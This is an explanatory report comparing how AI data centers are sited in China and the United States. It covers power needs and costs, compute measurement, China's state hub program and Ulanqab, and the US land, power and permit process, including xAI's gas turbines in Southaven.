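# Where AI compute is built in China and the United States: state planning and market siting compared

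## What decides where an AI data center is built?

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. In 2024 the United States accounted for about 45 percent of the electricity used by data centers of all kinds worldwide, and China for about 25 percent, according to Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Moving bits instead of watts*. China's central government names the regions where data centers should go and tries to steer approvals, money and electricity towards them. In the United States, companies pick their own sites and then compete for power and permits. Data centers in both countries house much the same kind of computer, and much of the siting problem follows from what those computers need.

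### What is inside, and how to measure it

The basic unit is the rack, a cabinet of computers. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). It stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-center rack, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware and economics of AI. Manufacturers pack the chips this tightly because the chips exchange data constantly. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside then release the heat. A substation and rows of backup generators, usually diesel, stand around the computer halls.

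When a company announces "a one-gigawatt data center", the gigawatt can mean several things, including the power for the whole site (total facility power) or for the computing equipment alone (IT power). The ratio of the first to the second is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of large AI sites, assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else. A gigawatt from the grid therefore provides about 830 megawatts of IT power at a hyperscaler's site and 710 at other sites. Only about 40 percent of a site's peak power goes to the AI chips themselves, according to a power breakdown by Epoch AI. It multiplies overheads of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for networking and other IT equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and losses, which gives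 2.44 watts of site power for each watt used by the chips.

Units of computing capacity are more confusing. An EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, but an operation can be a precise one on 64-bit numbers or a rough one on 8-bit numbers, and chips do the rough ones far faster. Rough arithmetic is enough for AI. Chips can also skip some of the zeros in a calculation, which is called sparsity and doubles the advertised speed. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page warns users to halve such figures if they do not use sparsity. The table shows how many of NVIDIA's H100 chips make one EFLOPS, based on the speeds NVIDIA lists.

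| Arithmetic counted | One H100, trillion operations per second | H100s needed for 1 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | about 29,400 |
| 32-bit | 67 | about 14,900 |
| 16-bit, no sparsity | about 990 | about 1,010 |
| 8-bit, no sparsity | 1,979 | about 505 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | about 253 |

One EFLOPS can be 250 chips or 29,000 of the same chip, depending on how it is measured. This makes China's official statistics hard to interpret. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports "intelligent computing power", which means computing power designed for AI, according to a translator's note from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The figure for the end of 2024 was 90 EFLOPS, just over 30 percent of the country's total computing power, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). One quarter later it was 748 EFLOPS and 35 percent, according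 to the Digital China Summit (2025). It is implausible that China installed seven times its existing stock in three months. Because the share hardly changed, general-purpose computing would also have had to grow about sevenfold, which is even less plausible. The most likely explanation is that the ministry changed how it counts, probably to lower-precision arithmetic, but this is an inference from the numbers.

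*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the later figure, 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, as 16-bit. By April 2026 the ministry's figure was 1,882 EFLOPS. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) puts the same capacity at roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the stricter standard of the Top500 supercomputer ranking. If the 1,882 figure is also 16-bit, it is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, or half that if the ministry counts sparsity.

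Epoch AI compares clusters at a fixed precision. It divides a cluster's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of one H100 and gives the result in H100-equivalents (H100e). OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is estimated to reach 2,000 EFLOPS when complete, or about a million H100e. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. It doesn't account for memory, the links between chips, or how much a cluster is used.

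### What a gigawatt costs

In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, which includes the facility, land and utility works. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the cost is closer to $30 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing this by the 1.14 overhead for other IT equipment gives about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

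Electricity costs far less than computing equipment in a separate Epoch AI model of a one-gigawatt American site. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average PUE of 1.14 and equipment that runs at 71 percent of capacity. Those inputs give a power bill of roughly $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total annual cost of $8.5 billion. Servers and networking come to more than $6 billion a year, at the model's annual capital charge of 24 percent.

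Doubling the price of electricity adds about 7 percent to a data center's annual cost, which a company may be willing to pay to get power a year or two sooner. The lifetime of the servers affects the annual cost far more than the price of electricity does. The annual cost is about $13 billion if the servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

The model uses American averages, so it applies only roughly to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to construct in China and $4 billion in the United States. The same discount on construction would cut Epoch AI's $38 billion figure by nearly $5 billion. The United States has the advantage in equipment, because its export controls leave Chinese data centers with less efficient chips.

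### The siting factors

Power is the most important factor, especially how soon a site can get it. Qu and colleagues note that a company can finish a very large data center in one to two years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight; in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, the wait for a connection is five to seven years. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many jurisdictions, two to three years for a transformer and around five years for a gas turbine. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site (behind-the-meter power), but they then often have to wait for a gas turbine.

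The amount of power needed also rules out most countries. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average power generation in the United States, 2.5 percent in China, and 90 percent in Britain.

Land is a smaller concern, but developers look for large, level parcels with room for later phases. The Abilene site covers 875 acres. Fiber-optic cable also has to reach the site. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, reviews the literature on site selection and ranks fiber nearly as high as power, while Epoch AI thinks everything other than power matters much less. Ma's ranking covers data centers in general, including those that serve websites and banks, so Epoch AI's view is probably more accurate for a campus that mainly trains AI models.

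Data centers are easier to cool in mild climates, where outside air can provide part of the cooling for more of the year, and in places with plentiful water. Evaporative towers consume water, while air-cooled chillers avoid most of that use but generally need more electricity. Ma finds that access to power often outweighs concern about water, and Abilene, in hot and dry West Texas, is consistent with that finding.

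Labor matters mostly during construction. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, whereas a finished data center employs dozens to a few hundred people. The IEA reports a severe global shortage of specialized power engineers and site technicians, who are even harder to hire in a remote location.

Taxes matter in choosing a site because so much of the money is spent on equipment. At an illustrative rate of 6 percent, sales tax on $26 billion of servers and networking equipment would be almost $1.6 billion, or more than two and a half years of electricity costs. Most American states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax.

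An American builder also typically needs building, water and air-quality permits, the last because backup diesel generators pollute when they run. Objections from neighbors can block or delay a project. The IEA cites a count of 20 American projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Builders also avoid areas prone to floods and earthquakes, and since the Middle East conflict of 2026 they have had reason to consider the risk of missile strikes.

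### How far from the user?

The remaining factor is distance to users, which matters more for inference than for training. Training is the long computation that produces a model. No user is waiting on it, so the site can be as far from users as the builder likes. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, usually while someone waits for the response.

Distance, however, adds little to the time a user waits for a model's answer. Epoch AI gives the example of a model in Texas and a user in New York, 2,500 kilometers away. Light in fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the answer takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel. Reaching Tokyo, 10,000 kilometers away, would take 50 milliseconds. At 100 words per second, the model takes 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word reply, 800 times as long as the reply takes to reach New York.

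Qu and colleagues set a stricter limit of 100 milliseconds for the round trip. They allow 5 milliseconds for processing and 0.01 milliseconds per kilometer, and add 20 percent to the distance because cables do not run straight. The maximum distance is then about 7,900 kilometers (95 divided by 0.012), more than the width of either country. Some work must stay close, such as the control of robots and other safety-critical machines, and Qu and colleagues put it at 5 percent of computing demand. They treat another 25 percent of AI work as free to run anywhere at any time. Both shares are assumptions in their model rather than measurements.

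Distance also matters between the chips in a training run, because they must keep exchanging results, which is simplest on a single campus. Companies can link several campuses by fiber, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects them to do so if training outgrows what one power plant can supply. Until then, training favors a few very large sites, so builders need a supplier that can deliver a gigawatt to one place.

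Data centers are mostly still built near cities, even though these factors might seem to favor remote sites. Of 21 very large AI sites in the United States that the IEA examined, 19 were within 65 kilometers of the center of a city of at least 100,000 people. That is a low threshold, which even Abilene meets, but it suggests that builders still want what a town offers, such as existing grid lines and a workforce. More than half of the data center capacity planned or under construction worldwide is in existing clusters.

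### Two ideal types

The comparison between China and the United States is largely about who weighs these factors. Two ideal types, meaning deliberately pure cases to compare real ones with, are a useful starting point.

| | State-planned siting | Market-led siting |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the site? | A government names the regions; builders find plots within them | The company |
| Who supplies power? | State grid companies, on lines that planners order | A utility, an independent generator or the company's own plant |
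| Who finances it? | Public budgets, state banks and state-owned firms | Company cash, bond buyers and private lenders |
| Who can refuse? | Officials with approval powers, up to the central government | Utilities, local boards, regulators and investors, each for their own part |

Neither country relies purely on state planning or on the market. At least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centers by late 2025, according to the IEA, and the federal government has tried to speed up permits. China has designated eight computing hubs, but senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centers, and many projects have been cancelled. The warnings imply that the plan does not decide every project.

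### Why the address matters for governing AI

A data center's location determines whose law applies to it. A government can inspect, license or disconnect a data center on its own territory, and it can meter the electricity going in. It has much less control over a model that its citizens use from a data center abroad, and the network delay is too small to matter for most purposes.

Analysts who want to count AI compute also have to start with sites. From a site they can estimate its IT power, then the type and number of chips, then the H100-equivalents, with some error at each step. Large campuses are hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate their capacity from satellite images. Small sites are harder to track, and Epoch AI warns that those below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Its database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026,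 with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Analysts also may not know who uses a site, because AI companies rent much of their compute under contracts that are often secret.

A government that specifies where data centers should go at least knows where to start looking for them, but that knowledge is useful only insofar as builders chose those places.

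## How does China's central plan steer data centers, and do they follow it?

"East Data, West Computing" is a Chinese government program to send data from the country's crowded, wealthy east to be processed in the west, where land is cheaper, the weather is cooler, and wind and solar power are more plentiful. In 2022 the east had 80 percent of China's computing capacity and the west had 70 percent of its renewable energy, according to Irene and Nick in ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*. The program follows three national projects of the 2000s that carry water, gas and electricity across China. Analysts disagree about how much computing has moved west, partly because the slogan sounds like a bigger move than planners proposed.

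### From eight hubs to "8+10+3"

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, first used the phrase in March 2020, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The Chinese government set out the details in May 2021 in its implementation plan for the computing hubs (*全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*). Four of the eight hubs cover regions with many users: Beijing with neighboring Tianjin and Hebei; the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai; Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao; and Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have plenty of renewable energy.

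Planners wanted the populous hubs to coordinate data centers in the cities with those in the surrounding areas, so that large facilities would not run short of land, water and power. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia would handle less urgent work from across the country, such as offline analysis, storage and backup. Provinces outside the hubs would build on a moderate scale for local users. The plan lists AI inference among the tasks that need a quick response, with a one-way network delay of no more than 20 milliseconds. It was issued 18 months before ChatGPT came out and does not mention AI training.

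In February 2022 the NDRC and three other agencies approved the eight hubs and the ten clusters within them, as Huanqiu's *加快打造全国算力“一张网”* reported. A cluster is much smaller than a hub. The Yangtze River Delta hub spans several provinces, whereas the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, lists the Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia as two development zones. Some clusters, such as Zhangjiakou (northwest of Beijing), Wuhu (up the Yangtze from Shanghai) and Shaoguan (in northern Guangdong), are within reach of the big eastern cities. Others, such as Zhongwei in Ningxia and Qingyang in Gansu, are far from those cities.

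The wording became stricter in July 2024, when the government's action plan on greener data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, called for "rigid constraints" on siting and directed new large data centers to the clusters as a priority. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the program and adds the aim of an integrated national computing network, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). In April 2026 the leadership listed that network as one of six kinds of national infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes the current layout as "8+10+3", meaning eight hubs, ten clusters, and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity.

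The "3" reflects a change in what the program is for. Damien Ma, director of the research center Carnegie China, compares the last two five-year energy plans in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026). The older plan repeatedly mentions building data centers efficiently. The June 2026 plan drops the term "data centers" and treats "computing power" as a source of electricity demand, which planners want to connect directly to wind and solar plants. Ma concludes that Beijing now wants computing to absorb surplus renewable power. The 2021 plan already favored renewable energy, but mainly as a supply for data centers.

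### Who decides what

| | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| NDRC | Names hubs and clusters with other agencies; leads on efficiency rules for new projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Sets industry targets for capacity, efficiency and network speed |
| National Data Administration, founded in 2023 | Coordinates the program and the national computing network |
| Provinces and cities | Draft the hub plans, propose sites, divide up energy quotas, offer land and subsidies |
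| State telecom companies | Build and run data centers and the lines between them |
| Private companies | Choose among the hubs, or build elsewhere, and decide what to run where |

Much of the detailed planning happens in the provinces. Under the 2021 plan, the governments in each hub draft its layout, sites, scale and entry standards, and submit them to the NDRC, MIIT, the cyberspace regulator and the energy administration. Hanso notes that senior provincial officials lead the working groups in several hubs. In the 2024 plan, four central agencies share responsibility for the siting targets, so it is hard to tell which of them would be held responsible if the targets were missed.

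The three state telecom companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) are among the largest investors. In Hanso's list of investors, each has put money into at least four hubs or clusters, while no private company has invested in more than three. Tencent invested in Guizhou and Ningxia, Alibaba in Zhangjiakou, and ByteDance in Wuhu and the Guangdong hub. Private companies can therefore choose where to invest, and several chose places close to the coast. They also have less need to build, because Chinese technology companies rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own. Damien Ma gives this as one reason they spend so much less than American companies.

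### What a builder has to get through

A company needs an energy quota before it can build a large data center. Provinces divide limited quotas among their industries, and in the 2021 plan the central agencies promised to help find quota for qualifying projects, but only for those inside the clusters. This help is probably the most valuable benefit of hub status, along with priority for new network links and pilot schemes.

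Officials then review the project's energy plans, including its expected efficiency, its servers and how it will use renewable power. Under the 2024 plan, new large data centers had to reach a PUE of 1.25 by the end of 2025. Those in the hubs had to reach 1.2, and more than 80 percent of their electricity had to be green. The clusters' average PUE was about 1.3 in 2025, according to Huanqiu, so many older facilities would not meet the standard for new ones. Companies can meet the green-power rule by buying certificates, so the rule has less influence on where they build than it seems to.

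A city should also not plan a new cluster or more large projects if it already has data centers that have run for over a year and less than half of the city's rack space is in use. This rule applies only "in principle", a phrase that appears throughout these documents and lets officials make exceptions. More recently, the central government has required large projects to get national approval before construction starts, according to research by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, reported in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). This is the strongest control because it takes the final decision away from local officials who want the project.

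Rich cities also set their own limits on data centers. The Beijing municipal government's 2021 rules require commercial data centers to generate at least 30,000 to 80,000 yuan in tax per rack each year, depending on the district, and steer work that tolerates delay to Hebei and Tianjin. Shanghai invited companies to compete for about 30,000 racks in its first batch of 2021. At the stated 6 kilowatts per rack, the batch came to about 180 megawatts of IT power, less than one large AI campus uses today.

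Poorer provinces instead offer companies incentives to come. Fortune (2026) mentions discounted land and aggressive local subsidies. According to Tao, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large facilities that use Chinese chips, and data centers with government support must now use only Chinese chips. The electricity discounts seem to conflict with the 2024 action plan, in which the central government told provinces to abolish their own cheap tariffs for energy-intensive industries. But the plan also promises faster reviews and secure power for AI centers of national importance, so an exception for AI would not be surprising.

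Direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, and the head of the National Data Administration said this had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan in total. Central funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for the national data infrastructure.

Finally, the government sets targets for how much computing power should be in the hubs. In July 2021 MIIT set a goal of over 70 percent of all computing power by the end of 2023, as reported by Yang (2021) in *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展*. The 2024 plan calls for at least 60 percent of new computing power by the end of 2025. Neither target is very demanding if officials count whole provinces. The hubs touch 14 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, where much of the demand is.

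### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. The NDRC and other agencies were drafting the plan, and state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the facilities, according to *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026). *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (Nieuws.nl, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that most of the money would come from government bonds and state funds for strategic technologies. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, which would shut out most sales by Nvidia and AMD, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

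All of these details come from unnamed people who described a draft, and the sum could change. It's also unclear how much of the sum would be new money rather than spending the telecom companies had already planned. The commitment to a national computing network is official, and appears in both the 15th Five-Year Plan and the April 2026 decision.

The planned $295 billion is large for a government program but modest by American standards. It works out to about $59 billion a year, while Virata puts expected spending on AI infrastructure by American technology companies at more than $700 billion in 2026. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Epoch AI's figure for American sites, the plan would pay for almost 8 gigawatts. The plan might matter more for who decides where data centers are built. If state telecom companies ran most of the new capacity, the government would have much more direct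 control over its location than it has over where Alibaba or ByteDance builds.

### Did computing move west?

Irene and Nick think data centers mostly did not follow the central plan. Their main evidence is CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces. The top ten, in order, are Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of these are in the east. Irene and Nick argue that Chinese companies build on the outskirts of rich cities, as companies do elsewhere. Beijing's data centers spill over into Hebei, the Yangtze Delta cities' into nearby parts of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, and Guangzhou's and Shenzhen's into cheaper parts of Guangdong.

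They also doubt the economic case for building data centers in the west. The NDRC justified the program by noting that electricity can be 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But operating costs exclude chips and construction, and ChinaTalk puts electricity at only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt facility over three years. Staffing is another of their objections. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5 percent of China's data-center workers were in North, East and South China. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because North China usually includes Inner Mongolia.

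The ranking is good evidence that most computing stayed in the east, but poor evidence that builders ignored the plan. All of the ten provinces except Shanxi and Shandong belong to hubs, and Hebei, in first place, contains the Zhangjiakou cluster. In 2021, planners asked builders to go to the outskirts of rich cities, at least for work that needs a quick response, so a company can follow the plan without going west. Irene and Nick acknowledge that only four of the eight hubs are really remote.

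The eight hubs held more than 80 percent of China's AI computing power by the end of March 2026, according to official statistics that Wang and Wu report in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This share doesn't show whether computing power has moved west, because it includes data centers near Shanghai as well as those in Gansu.

This figure is also easy to confuse with an older one from Wang (2025), *“东数西算”枢纽节点智算规模占比超八成*, which reported that AI computing made up 80.8 percent of the hubs' 215.5 EFLOPS of capacity in March 2025. The older figure is AI's share of capacity within the hubs, not the hubs' share of the national total. It implies that the hubs had 174 EFLOPS of AI computing, but the official national totals are too inconsistent to show whether the hubs' share rose or fell.

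The best evidence for a move west comes from very large sites and unfinished projects. Damien Ma's map, built from public sources, shows the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, with smaller ones in the Yangtze Delta and Guangdong. A map of the largest clusters will tend to miss the many mid-sized data centers that make up much of the east's capacity, so it can be consistent with CAICT's ranking. Ma also notes that the big clusters are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar power. A successful plan would produce this pattern, but surplus power is also cheap, which would attract companies without any plan.

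The north and northwest have more than half of China's data-center pipeline but a much smaller share of the operating fleet, according to BloombergNEF. It expects the region to overtake the established urban centers by 2028 and to have perhaps a third of national capacity by 2030. Morgan Stanley also forecasts that remote regions will take about 70 percent of new orders, or 3.3 gigawatts in 2027, according to China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026). Pipelines overstate what companies will build, so some of these projects will probably never open. Still, both forecasts suggest that the west will have a substantial share of China's data centers.

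Tao found in late 2025 that the most advanced AI facilities were in rich cities, while many western data centers offered general-purpose computing and storage. Some Chinese analysts had already renamed the program "Eastern Data, Western Storage", Hanso reports. One reason for this split is the cost of moving data. A private line that carries one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75 percent of the total cost of a task. Traffic from Qingyang in Gansu goes west to Lanzhou before turning east.

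Tao's description seems right for much of the west in 2025, but not for Inner Mongolia in 2026. The region had 315 EFLOPS of computing power in May 2026, of which 297 EFLOPS was for AI, according to China Daily. That was about one-seventh of China's AI total, which makes Inner Mongolia one of the country's main locations for AI computing.

### Ulanqab

Most of the excitement is about Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing. By January 2024, it had signed 31 data-center projects worth 85.8 billion yuan and had 14,000 petaflops of capacity, according to China Daily's *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (2024). By October 2026, it had signed 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan and had 190,000 petaflops, over 90 percent of it for AI, according to local authorities cited in Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab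 is emerging* (2026).

Local officials have an incentive to report high figures, and a change of units could explain part of the thirteenfold increase. Electricity use is a better check. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and officials expect it to use 9 billion in 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). The 2026 figure would be an average draw of about one gigawatt, up from about half a gigawatt in 2025. The forecast is plausible, since the local statistics bureau counted 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026.

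Outside estimates also suggest that the city's official total of 190,000 petaflops isn't inflated. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one campus there, which ByteDance may use, has the computing power of about 123,000 H100s and 221 megawatts of IT power. If the official total is measured at 16-bit precision, it equals roughly 190,000 H100s, and this campus would account for well over half of it. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach the equivalent of 388,000 H100s and 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027.

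Companies give ordinary commercial reasons for choosing Ulanqab. Caixin Global (2026) reports that electricity there costs 0.3 to 0.35 yuan (about 5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, the average temperature is 4.3°C, and the network delay to Beijing is about 4 milliseconds. It puts the saving on electricity for a one-gigawatt data center at 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year, which works out to 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A saving that large must be relative to somewhere that charges about 0.9 yuan, presumably an expensive eastern city. Even so, it is only about 9 percent of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's American model.

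Irene and Nick are therefore right that cheap electricity alone would not justify a move, and the amount of power available at one site matters more. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud, which operates nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers, told Caixin that the main bottleneck had moved from processors to storage and then to power. Wang said small groups of chips used to stay near the coast, while clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips have gone west. Training has moved to places with cheap energy, while inference has moved closer to users.

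Companies had already picked Ulanqab before the planners backed it. The city began to court data centers in 2013, Apple signed an agreement to build there in 2018, and Alibaba opened its first site there in 2020, two years before the program's launch. The planners then included Ulanqab's main data park in the Horinger cluster. Hub status presumably helped Ulanqab grow once demand for AI took off in late 2023.

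A rough comparison with other places suggests that hub status is neither necessary nor sufficient for attracting data centers. Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei are also official clusters, yet more than half of their rack space was empty in a 2025 assessment. Xinjiang, in the far northwest, is not a hub, but the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization, already had 37 data centers there in 2025. In June 2026 the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) endorsed a shared computing base in Xinjiang, even though Chongqing has a national cluster of its own.

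Restrictions in the east may have had more effect than encouragement in the west. BloombergNEF ranks the Yangtze Delta as the most competitive region for data centers, but expects energy quotas and high power prices to hold it back. Companies that can't build as much as they want in their preferred places may then choose the most convenient alternative. For companies in Beijing that is often Ulanqab, less than two hours away by high-speed train. Ulanqab is in a western hub, but it also fits Irene and Nick's description of a distant suburb. Hami in Xinjiang has cheap power too, but its network delay to Chongqing is about 50 milliseconds, and a local official told China Daily that machines there were idle for lack of people to run them.

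### Why local governments compete to host

Officials in poor provinces have few other ways to attract investment on this scale. Local leaders' careers depend partly on growth, and a data center adds billions of yuan to the investment figures as soon as construction starts, so the official who signed the contract may be promoted before the building is finished. In August 2026 Inner Mongolia signed 12 computing projects worth 186 billion yuan in one day, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Ulanqab's high-tech zone has nearly 30,000 construction workers, few of whom will still have work there when the buildings are finished.

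The provinces also have wind and solar power that they struggle to sell. Ulanqab's planners count about 10 gigawatts of wind and solar potential around the city's main data park, and building a data center to use that power takes less time than building a long-distance transmission line to export it. Huang Zhiqiang, a senior official in Inner Mongolia, told China Daily that the region wants to turn its wind and sunshine into computing instead of just exporting resources. Local officials hope the data centers will attract other businesses, such as server assembly and data labeling. Qingyang reports more than 500 AI-related companies with $1.28 billion in revenue.

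It's less clear whether the benefits last. *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素* (Dong, Dong and Ma, 2026) studied listed Chinese companies from 2014 to 2023 and found that the program raised companies' use of data, promoted regional growth and reduced regional inequality. But its data end less than two years after the launch, before most of the AI construction. Its measure of data use also comes partly from companies' annual reports, which may have mentioned data more often because the government was promoting it.

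Irene and Nick fear that the poorest provinces will end up with debts and empty buildings. Competition makes this more likely, because each local government pays for its own subsidies without knowing how many others are chasing the same customers. Planners had already warned in the 2021 plan against everyone rushing in at once. At least one city, Zhongwei, now pays builders only after they have found clients and installed the equipment.

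## How does a US developer get land, power and permits?

The United States has no equivalent of China's eight computing hubs. A developer can propose a data center wherever it can get land. It then needs the agreement of a utility, a local council, several state agencies and sometimes a federal one. Most of these bodies can delay or stop a project, but almost none can tell the developer where to build.

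### From land option to operation

| Step | What the developer needs | Who can refuse or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land | An option to buy the site | The landowner |
| Utility request | A promise to study a load of a given size by a given date | The utility |
| Grid study | A list of the upgrades the site would need, with costs | The utility and the regional grid operator |
| Service contract | A price, a start date and terms for paying for upgrades | The utility and the state utility commission |
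| Zoning | Rezoning or a special permit, unless the land already allows it | The city council or county board, and in some places voters |
| Air and water permits | Permission to run generators, draw water and discharge it | State or local environmental agencies, federal agencies and courts |
| Tax deal | Relief from sales or property tax | State and county governments |
| Construction | Building permits, equipment and workers | Local inspectors and suppliers |

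The order in which developers secure land, power and permits varies, and they usually work on several steps at once. They often start by buying an option, which is the right to purchase a piece of land at an agreed price within a set period. If the utility or the council rejects the project, the developer loses little more than the option fee. Many developers use subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. This helps stop landowners from raising their prices, but it also keeps residents from learning about the project. Some states now restrict these agreements, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* by Data Center Watch (2026), a group that tracks political risks to American projects.

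Developers usually request power before buying land, because the land is of little use without power. The utility, and often the regional grid operator, studies whether existing lines and substations can carry the load. New power plants go through a standard federal process for connecting to the grid, but large power users don't, so the rules for them have varied by utility. Developers also tend to request power from several utilities for the same project, which lengthens the queues.

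The wait can be longer if the site needs new power plants as well as new lines. Ma compared American counties before and after their first data center and found a jump in new generating capacity about three years later. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but the delay roughly matches the time a utility needs to build and connect a plant.

The service contract then settles who pays for the upgrades. State utility commissions generally have to approve the contract or the tariff it is based on. Special tariffs for very large users are spreading, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. They typically make a data center pay for a minimum amount of power each month, even if it uses less.

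Residents have the most influence at the zoning stage. A council normally has to hold a public hearing before it can rezone farmland for industry, and it can reject the change. Developers can avoid that vote if the land already has industrial zoning, which is one attraction of old factory and power plant sites.

State agencies issue most of the permits required under the Clean Air Act, the main federal air-pollution law, including those for backup generators. A developer in Rankin County, Mississippi, has applied to run 50 diesel generators, as Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*. The proposed permit would allow each engine to run up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and without limit in emergencies, but it doesn't clearly define an emergency.

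States and counties compete for projects by offering tax relief. In Mississippi, some of these deals last for decades, although a planned group of six data centers in Southaven, a suburb of Memphis, should bring only about 100 jobs in total.

### Colossus 2 and the turbines across the state line

Southaven is also where Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, avoided the wait for grid power. The company, now part of SpaceX, was building a data center called Colossus 2 nearby in Memphis, Tennessee. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the first cluster of chips was probably running by mid-October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. By June 2026 the site had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power.

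xAI powered the site this quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have chosen Southaven to get faster approval. That is plausible, since the turbines at xAI's first Memphis data center had already drawn accusations of clean-air violations. But the Southaven site is a former power plant, so xAI may have wanted it anyway.

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI it could run turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit (Daily Memphian, *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis*, 2025). The regulator called the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long required permits for such turbines, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators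 greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

xAI started with 18 turbines and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The number later reached 69. In March 2026 the state's permit board had unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines to replace the temporary ones, as the Mississippi Free Press reported. Emails that opponents obtained suggest that state officials were in a hurry to finish the permit, according to the Tri-State Defender. The permanent turbines then arrived late, so in July the state let 13 of the temporary ones run past the 12-month limit, as Mississippi Today reported in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The exemption depended on the turbines being temporary, so the state was stretching its own exception.

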